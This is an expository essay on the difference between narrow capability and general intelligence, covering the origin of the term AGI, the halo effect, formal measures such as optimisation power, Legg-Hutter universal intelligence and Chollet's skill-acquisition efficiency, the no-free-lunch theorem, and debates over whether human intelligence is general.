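# Narrow Capability, General Intelligence and the Halo Effect in Talk about AGI

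## What "narrow", "general" and "halo effect" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do well at, or learn to do well at, a very wide range of tasks, normally at or above the human level. General intelligence is the capacity such a machine would supposedly have. Narrow capability is skill at one bounded kind of task, and it implies nothing about skill at other tasks. But people often see a machine do one thing very well and conclude that it could do many others. In many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), people assume a general ability without showing that it exists.

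In the spring of 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its ability was narrow: it would have needed reprogramming to play draughts, and its special-purpose chess chips would have been no help with a medical diagnosis. A general system, according to the online reference entry *general intelligence*, could learn a tremendous variety of subjects, including some it had no knowledge of when its makers switched it on. The model is human beings, who worked out how to engineer skyscrapers although nobody is born able to do it. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, explains the difference in terms of transfer, which is improvement at one task that comes from learning another. A narrow system has little or no transfer, while a general one would apply what it had learned in any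 field to any other.

Before there were good chess programs, many people assumed that a computer would have to master "thinking" in order to play. *The AI Progress Paradox* explains that they assumed this because the only known chess players were people, who can also do many other things. Programmers instead wrote programs that searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the position at the end of each, a method that has very little to do with general intelligence. Inferring "can think" from "plays chess" was reasonable for people, but the inference failed for machines.

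### Models, training, benchmarks and language models

Deep Blue's engineers put much of its chess knowledge in by hand. Most AI since then uses machine learning instead. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which determine what numbers it outputs for a given set of input numbers. For example, a model might take the brightness of each point in a chest X-ray and output the probability of pneumonia. Large models have many billions of parameters, far too many to choose one by one.

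Training sets the model's parameters. A computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and measures the mistake as a single number, the loss L. It then shifts every parameter w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many repetitions the model does well on its examples. Developers also want generalisation, which the glossary in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) defines as good performance on new data from outside the training set. The corresponding failure is overfitting, where the model matches the accidental details of its examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

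Generalisation in this technical sense differs from generality, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that reads new chest scans as accurately as the old ones has generalised, but it still reads only chest scans. The same glossary calls generalisation a sign that a model can apply its knowledge to "different situations". That is reasonable if the situations are other scans, but nobody has tested the claim for other kinds of work.

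A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Some benchmarks are exams written for people, such as the SAT or the American bar exam. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that a high score on these exams does not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, and that a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. An exam for lawyers tests a few skills and relies on people who have those skills also tending to have many others that it leaves out. A machine's score does not show whether it has those other skills.

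A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple units that each combine numbers from the layer before and pass on a result. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then to answer questions, reason through problems and act, for instance by writing and running code. Such a model is hard to classify as narrow or general. Its initial training has a single task, as Deep Blue did, but predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about the world the text describes, and the resulting system can attempt almost anything a user can put into words.

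How well a system performs is therefore separate from how broad its abilities are. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives two examples. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, on the view Musser reports, already general. Someone who calls a system "more intelligent" may mean that it performs better or that it is broader, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

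### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which examines how the balance of power would change once machines could run factories and armies. The paper defines AGI as systems that match or exceed the brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind at almost any stage of an industrial or military operation. Its examples include managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

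This definition leaves out a striking amount. Gubrud wrote that the systems need not copy the brain, be conscious, or have any competence that their job does not strictly require. He also expected real AI systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to develop through varied and unexpected forms. He did argue that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a computer does not tire, it has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and its owners can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. These are known properties of computers, and one can examine each of them separately.

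The phrase did not catch on at the time, and other researchers came up with it independently. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI and had no good title for it. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, answered an email asking for suggestions with "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had also considered "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing, but they saw two drawbacks. Its opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly insulting name for other people's systems, such as Deep Blue, which played chess well. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines can have minds.

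Goertzel, who did most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence", liked it partly because it recalled the g factor, the statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. But he had a reservation about the word "general", which he never took to mean "good at everything". Some systems can be more general than others, but no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

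According to Mitchell, the term "AGI" was meant to mark a distinction from the AI research of the day. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some researchers felt that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games, with Deep Blue as the leading case, and had lost sight of the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. A new name helped them return to that goal. It also helped shield people from ridicule. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase".

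Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was working in AI at the time and remembers the new name differently, as "a pejorative". She told Scientific American that it arbitrarily divided the field into people whose work counted as meaningful, because they were openly pursuing a machine that could do everything a human can, and everyone else, whose work counted as frivolous. She added that many of the supposedly frivolous projects, including game-playing programs, later helped advance machine intelligence.

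Goertzel's story gives Bryson some support. He considered calling a book he edited "Real AI", so he had at least entertained the thought that other AI was not real, though he dropped that title and objected to the term "weak AI" as insulting. But Bryson's complaint about results is more important. If narrow projects produced the methods that broad systems now use, then the division between narrow and general AI was a poor guide to where progress would come from, whatever anyone intended by it.

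The meaning of "AGI" has changed since then. Mitchell notes that as machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, people quietly dropped physical tasks from the common definitions. "General" came to cover only cognitive tasks, and then only those a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Gubrud had expressly left consciousness out of the definition.

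### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive trait, or a good overall impression, raise our estimate of other traits for which we have no evidence. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying the ratings that army officers gave to the men under them. The officers scored each man separately on physical qualities (such as physique, bearing and voice), intelligence, leadership, and character (such as dependability and loyalty).

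Thorndike then looked at how the scores went together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when one score reveals nothing about another and 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect step. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports the figures for one officer who had rated 137 aviation cadets:

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and physique | .51 |
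| Intelligence and leadership | .58 |
| Intelligence and character | .64 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. Taken at face value, the figure of .51 would mean that about a quarter of the variation in these cadets' intelligence went along with variation in their build. Eight judges also rated the cadets on general ability as officers and on flying, a highly specialised skill, and the average correlation between those two ratings was .67.

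Thorndike judged such figures "too high and too even". They were too high because build and intellect have little to do with each other. Their evenness is more telling, because real traits should be related to different degrees, some closely and some hardly at all. A rater who starts from one overall impression will instead push all the scores up or down together. Thorndike concluded in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) that the officers were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

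Correlations cannot quite prove this, because the better-built cadets may really have been somewhat brighter. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, made this objection to the whole correlational literature and ran an experiment to get round it. They showed 118 students a filmed interview with a Belgian psychology teacher who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him answer warmly, and half saw him answer coldly and distrustfully. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in the same way. When another group watched the films without sound, the difference in ratings almost vanished, so the man had not looked or moved differently. Most students denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed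 instead that his accent and manner had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak version of the halo effect, in which people guess at traits they know little about, from a strong version, in which people misjudge traits that are in plain view. Their experiment demonstrated the strong version.

The guess is not always a bad one. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of structured interviews, describes halo as having a valid component and an illusory one. When the overall impression predicts the specific trait, a rater who relies on it may do better than one who ignores it. Inferring one ability from another is a mistake only to the extent that the two don't go together in whatever is being judged. We have a century of data on how human abilities go together, but we have to find this out for machines.

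### A halo around a system and a halo around an idea

The halo effect can apply to AI systems that already exist. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that is good at detecting pneumonia on chest scans. People may credit it with general skill at diagnosis, although its success may not carry over to rarer diseases, unusual presentations or scans from a different population of patients. The paper calls this a fallacy of composition because it assumes that what is true of one part of the clinical work is true of the whole. It also suggests that people make this mistake more easily when they think of the system in human terms, because they then imagine a broader mental capacity behind the particular skill. Psychologists have begun to measure how people make such inferences. For any particular model, testing it on the rarer diseases is a simple,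 though sometimes expensive, way to check whether its skill extends to them.

That cure is not available for a system that nobody has built. Suppose an argument introduces "an AGI" as a machine of great intelligence, and a few lines later the machine is a brilliant scientist, a patient strategist, a persuasive talker and a shrewd judge of people. Nobody can test it on scans. The label has the same effect as the warm manner in the filmed interview, and every other trait is inferred from it. Yudkowsky (2007), in a blog post also called *The Halo Effect*, reviewed the evidence that people think better of those who are good-looking, and suggested that one should suspect a similar halo around intelligence. The post was about judgements of other people, but the suspicion seems at least as apt for imagined machines, because there are fewer facts about them to correct a false impression.

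A defender of the argument can reply that there is no halo effect here, because AGI means a machine that is good at all these things, including persuasion. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim true by definition. Someone still has to show that anyone will build such a machine, and that a machine with some of the listed abilities will have the others.

Three questions need separate answers here, and arguments about AGI tend to run them together.

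- Does a general capacity exist, in people or in machines, or is "general intelligence" a convenient name for a collection of separate skills? Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, raise the doubt on the human side. One common definition of AGI is a machine that can do everything a human can do, and they ask whether humans are truly general.
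- Has progress in AI come by way of such a capacity? Armstrong, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, argued before the arrival of large language models that it had not. Chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving had all yielded to systems that could do little else, and Armstrong concluded that one should lower one's estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. Language models, which do a great many things, make the question harder than it was then.
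- What may one predict about advanced AI systems without assuming a general capacity at the outset? A forecaster who gives up the assumption still has evidence to work with, such as what developers trained a system to do, where it has succeeded and failed, and how far gains at one task have brought gains at others.

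## Defining intelligence as optimisation across domains

Several researchers have tried to define general intelligence in machines precisely enough to measure it. Most of them start from how well a system achieves goals, and then require it to do so in many areas. Goal achievement is fairly easy to define, but breadth is much harder because somebody has to decide which areas count and how much each one matters.

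### Optimisation power

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means bringing about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as a chess program does when it reaches a win and not a draw. Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* describes how to put a number on it:

1. List the possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst.
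2. Take the outcome that the system brought about, and count how many outcomes are at least as good.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. Call this share p.
4. Calculate −log₂ p. This is the optimisation power, in bits.

Suppose a controller sets ten vents in a greenhouse, each either open or shut, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Here p is the fraction of settings that are at least as good as the one the controller finds. If it finds the best setting, p is 1/1,024 and its optimisation power is 10 bits. If it finds the fourth best, p is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and its optimisation power is 8 bits. If it finds a middling setting, with p equal to 1/2, its optimisation power is 1 bit. Each extra bit means that p is half as large.

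The number depends on how one describes the possibilities. If each vent has 100 positions instead of two, and the same setting is still the single best, the controller gets about 66 bits for doing what it did before. One reader of the post complained that the measure mostly reflects the size of the problem and leaves out how many attempts the system needed.

Measuring a system's optimisation power also requires knowing what the system prefers. After 30 coin flips, anyone could claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, and so credit the mind with 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed preference has to improve our predictions. Knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let us describe later events more briefly than we could without that knowledge. A preference invented afterwards to fit one sequence of coin flips doesn't help us predict the next sequence.

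Yudkowsky distinguished optimisation power from impressiveness. People judge a solution against what comes easily to a human mind, so they give a machine little credit for a solution they find obvious, even if few possible solutions are as good. He thought this was one reason so many people said AI had made no progress.

For most real problems, nobody can calculate the measure, because nobody can list and rank the outcomes. Yudkowsky accepted this and offered the measure as an ideal that practical methods could approximate.

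The word "efficient" in the definition refers to the resources a system uses. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by resources such as time or computing power, so that a controller that tries all 1,024 settings scores worse than one that goes almost straight to the best. He later admitted that this measure is crude. A system that gets 10 bits from one hour of computing has the same ratio as one that gets 20 bits from two hours, even though the second has hit a target 1,024 times smaller.

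### Weighing one domain against another

"Cross-domain" is meant to exclude systems like Deep Blue. Yudkowsky told a reader that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits a system achieves in an arbitrary domain. But he gave no rule for combining the bits from different domains, and the choice of rule greatly affects how intelligent a system is judged to be.

Take a specialist with 20 bits of optimisation power in chess and none in medicine, and a generalist with 10 bits in each. Here is how they compare under four simple rules:

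| Rule | Specialist (20 and 0) | Generalist (10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two scores | 20 | 20 |
| Take the higher score | 20 | 10 |
| Take the lower score | 0 | 10 |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | 100 |

Adding the bits from each task has the strongest mathematical justification. If the two tasks are independent, the chance of matching the generalist on both by luck is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, or about one in a million, which is 20 bits. The specialist's chess result alone is equally unlikely, so adding produces a tie. Anyone who thinks the generalist is more intelligent has to add a separate preference for breadth.

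One could instead weight each domain by how often its tasks come up. If a share w of the tasks is chess, the specialist averages 20w bits and the generalist averages 10, so the specialist scores higher whenever chess makes up more than half the tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from a more general version of this framework that every notion of AGI depends on the mix of tasks. Anyone who calls a system an AGI has to specify which tasks they mean, how often each one occurs, how they measure performance and what resources the system may use.

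Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. But when a score is an average over tasks, and no single task can count for more than a fixed amount, a small change in the mix moves the score only a little. The result is therefore a concern mainly for systems that barely qualified, though anyone who calls a system an AGI needs to specify the tasks.

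Systems can be compared without weights. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Under this rule, neither the specialist nor the generalist is more adaptable, since each can do something the other can't. That seems reasonable, but it leaves most pairs of real systems unranked.

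### Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did choose a set of weights. They began with an informal definition of intelligence, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it piece by piece into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

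- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and produces the next observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. A game of chess can take this form, and so can a maze or a stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
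- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, somewhere between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

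The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favoured the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The "right" continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

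A version with three environments shows how the weights affect the total score. Suppose the environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores a perfect 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others has a total of 1/1,024. A mediocre generalist that scores 0.5 in the two simpler environments and 0 in the most complex one has a total of 5/64, which is 80 times as high.

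Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue. They compare it with a basic learning program that keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn simple regularities in a great many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing, so its universal intelligence is higher. They are much less sure about people. Human brains are specialised for handling what human senses deliver, and they suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

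Unlike Yudkowsky, they left computing resources out of the definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed does affect the score, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment in E that fits its history, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

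No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate K(μ) in general. To be certain that a program is the shortest one, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the ones that do. Even if AIXI were given the complexities, working through all possible futures would take far too much computation. Bennett notes that researchers have built working approximations of AIXI. But the proof that AIXI has the highest score applies to the ideal agent, and extending it to an approximation would require further argument.

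### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, and for many purposes this hardly matters. But each extra bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

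Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be if the choice of machine is unrestricted.

Their construction starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Then they pick a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum. Doing nothing now earns a score very close to the maximum. An AIXI that uses this machine to form its expectations will also do nothing, unless it already expects almost no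 reward from carrying on. Because it never tries anything else, it never learns that doing so would not have ended its reward. If we measure this AIXI on an ordinary reference machine where activity is rewarded, its score can be close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

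A better-designed agent can avoid part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to methods that make AIXI explore more, so that it tests its initial expectations instead of just acting on them. However, Leike and Hutter note that one such agent has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The score also still depends on the reference machine, however much the agent explores.

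I think the natural conclusion is Majumdar's again, reached from the other side.

### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

All the measures so far score performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply unlimited training data.

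Chollet illustrates the second way with a program that stores a huge table of situations and the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples, it could master any one video game, but the table wouldn't help it play a different game. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players at a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

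Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from anything it had met before. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and spend ten hours on a game that is new to them and to their developers. The one that ends up playing better is more intelligent by this measure. The game must be new to the developers because they could otherwise solve it themselves and write the solution into the program. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was in the person who worked out the solution.

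This approach also needs a stated range of tasks, and Chollet chooses those within human experience. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He holds that general intelligence comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of tasks, so aiming for "universal" intelligence makes no sense. Bennett replies that Chollet's definition still has the reference machine problem, because its formal version also uses Kolmogorov complexity.

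Other critics think the definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of abstract puzzles that people find easy, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

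The definition also has a practical limit. A system that had learned almost every human job from an enormous amount of training data could do those jobs and still score poorly. An employer would care about whether it could do the jobs, while Chollet's measure matters more to someone who wants to know how the system will handle work that nobody has prepared it for.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory seems to rule out a general learner. The theorem, which has several versions, states that all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, so none does better than guessing.

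A tiny case is enough to see why. Take three points, A, B and C, and suppose that each has a hidden label, yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner always predicts that C has the same label as B, and another always predicts the opposite:

| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
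| no | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever labels the learner sees on A and B, exactly two of the eight labellings fit them, and those two disagree about C, so any prediction about C is right for one and wrong for the other.

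The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. On that assumption, the labels we have seen are no evidence about the ones we haven't, so no algorithm can learn from them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption as the weak point in the common argument that the theorem rules out general-purpose algorithms and that researchers should therefore stick to particular domains.

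Suppose instead that the world has some regularity, in that neighbouring points tend to share a label. Let the all-yes and all-no labellings each have probability 1/4, and the other six 1/12 each. The "same as B" learner is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and its rival with probability 1/3.

The real world is more like the second case. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of uniformity absurd when applied to real situations, since it makes random data as likely as data with a pattern. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem does not apply to their own measure, because it gives more weight to simple environments. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) extends the reply to present-day machine learning. It argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks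 have built-in biases that suit that structure well.

I find this reply convincing as an argument that the theorem does not rule out broad learners, but the reply does not show how broad a learner can be. Chess positions, protein shapes and office politics all have structure, and a method that exploits one kind may be of little use with another. Researchers have to test whether the same method works for all of them.

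### What if breadth costs too much?

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Armstrong regarded the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs a system that does well in every possible environment, and doing well in most would be enough. But he wondered whether a more relevant limit might hold, so that a generalist could be built but would be very weak compared with a specialist.

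Armstrong's example has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three, so a very low score on any of them is a severe handicap. He then asks us to imagine that the following three systems take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
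| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided system has the most power, even though multiplying abilities gives a higher result when they are balanced. For a fixed total of 30 points, an even split gives 1,000 and a split of (20, 5, 5) gives only 500. The specialist has more power because Armstrong assumes that the effort needed for 30 points of balanced ability would produce 110 points of lopsided ability. He gives a possible reason, which is that social skill might be fairly easy to build but depend on a delicate arrangement that extra spatial ability would upset. Still, he made up the figures for how much ability the effort produces. If the same effort produced a generalist with 14 in each ability instead of 10, its power would be 2,744, which is more than the specialist's.

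An obvious solution is to connect several specialists, and Armstrong usually pictured dangerous AI as a network like this. If a (100, 5, 5) system and a (5, 100, 5) system could each contribute its best ability, the pair would have a power of 50,000. But Armstrong asks us to suppose that they combine badly and reach only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist has alone.

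Readers disagreed about how likely that was. One pointed out that mathematicians already know an excellent method for combining the forecasts of several predictors. Armstrong answered that the method works for predictors of the same thing, while the hard part is connecting, say, a program that handles social situations with one that predicts the stock market. Another reader gave the example of planning a voyage like Columbus's. Someone has to divide time among courting royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and a specialist in any one of these tasks cannot decide how to divide it.

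Wei Dai, another participant, asked why, if specialists need so many fewer resources, evolution had not produced a separate species for each job that people can train for, such as chemical engineering. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide. He suggested that a modest amount of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially when each generation can build on what earlier ones learned.

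I think the most useful reply was that the nearest thing to a general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills. It would produce specialised modules for whatever task came up, without being good at everything itself. This is close to Chollet's definition, and it makes the choice between generalists and specialists less stark, because a single broad learner could produce many narrow experts. Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar position. They want AI to embrace specialisation, yet the goal they propose is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which is a very broad ability to learn.

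Armstrong still believed that general intelligence was possible, and offered the model as a reason to examine the idea more closely. Developers have since produced large language models with many abilities from a single training process, so it is now less natural to assume that every added ability must come at the expense of the others. But these language models do not fully show how much each ability limits the others, and definitions of intelligence cannot show this. Nor does a definition of intelligence show that anyone can build a machine with much of it. For example, AIXI has the highest score that Legg and Hutter's formula allows, but no computer can run it.

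## Whether one general ability lies behind many skills

The best evidence that a general capacity exists comes from comparing people with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet people do chemistry, write tax law, compose fugues and land probes on Mars, while chimpanzees do none of this. Natural selection cannot have prepared people for each of these fields separately, because none of them existed while the human brain was evolving. Beavers build dams and bees build combs by instinct, whereas people have neither instinct but have learned to build dams and keep bees.

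So something in human brains must help with a great many fields at once. If each field needed its own evolved equipment, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a single species to have all of it. Wei Dai's question about chemical engineers, in the discussion under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, relies on the same point. Armstrong had objected that people are poor general intelligences by any objective measure, since they would be hopeless at predicting what a random, complicated computer program will do. Wei Dai replied that nothing with limited computing power can do that, so it doesn't count against people in particular.

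The comparison shows that human abilities in many fields share some causes. It does not show that there is only one shared cause, or that such a cause would help in every field. It also does not show that a machine needs the same cause to do well at any particular task, and chess programs clearly did not need it.

### Shared modules and accumulated culture

One rival explanation is that the brain has many separate abilities, or modules, each useful in many fields. Potters and surgeons both have to correct their hand movements from moment to moment, and generals and novelists both have to work out what other people believe. Someone with a few dozen such abilities could learn pottery, surgery, warfare or fiction, even if no single ability is used in all four. One participant in the discussion with Armstrong suggested that people can learn a skill only if its subject maps easily onto one of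 the brain's "native architectures".

The two explanations predict different failures. If people have one all-purpose learner, they should find a new task hard only to the extent that it is complicated. If they have many modules, they should also do badly at some quite simple tasks that don't suit any of the modules.

Culture is another rival explanation. People with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000 years without farming or writing, so the brain alone does not produce chemical engineering. A modern chemical engineer learned chemistry from teachers and books that pass on centuries of other people's work. When we compare her with a chimpanzee, we credit her brain with the work of millions of people, which exaggerates the difference between the two brains. This was part of Armstrong's answer to Wei Dai.

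But culture cannot be the whole explanation either. Several psychologists in the twentieth century raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the animals learned to read a book or do long division. To benefit from culture, a creature has to be able to learn from others about almost any subject. That is already a broad capacity, though more modest than the capacity to invent every field from nothing. It could rest on one mechanism or on many, and we cannot tell which from the comparison with chimpanzees.

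### Are people specialists?

Some critics deny that human intelligence is general. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues this in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so humans are not general if another agent can learn even one task that they cannot. He lists several such tasks that narrow AI systems could already do, including working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes.

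Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut a baby's fibres and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. Every point of the image would still reach the brain, so no information would be lost, and a learner without built-in assumptions would do as well as with the original order. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring points of the image. This is a prediction, since nobody has done the experiment.

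Chollet's example of drawing a route through a set of points comes from tests. People are good at finding a short route, but when researchers ask for the longest route, people do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The instructions differ by one word, but human vision seems to help only with short paths. The module explanation predicts this sort of failure. Chollet also mentions problems in four or more dimensions, which people cannot picture, and multiplying ten-digit numbers, which takes more working memory than they have.

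Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues add that the usual argument for human generality is circular, because people define "general" by what people can do and then find that people are general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time but loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

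This example shows that the limit of human skill at chess is low, but it is weak evidence about how broad human abilities are. A defender of general intelligence could also use it, since nobody evolved an instinct for chess, yet Carlsen learned to play extremely well by the standards of any known species. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Chess and programming fit within that range only if they reuse abilities that evolved for something else. With that addition, the claim is close to the module explanation and no longer conflicts with the comparison between people and chimpanzees.

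LeCun had dismissed general intelligence as "complete BS". In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis thinks that brains fall short of universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures, but are still "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis and Elon Musk also argue that the human brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer. With enough time, memory and data, they argue, the brain could learn anything computable.

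Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. On this view, people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

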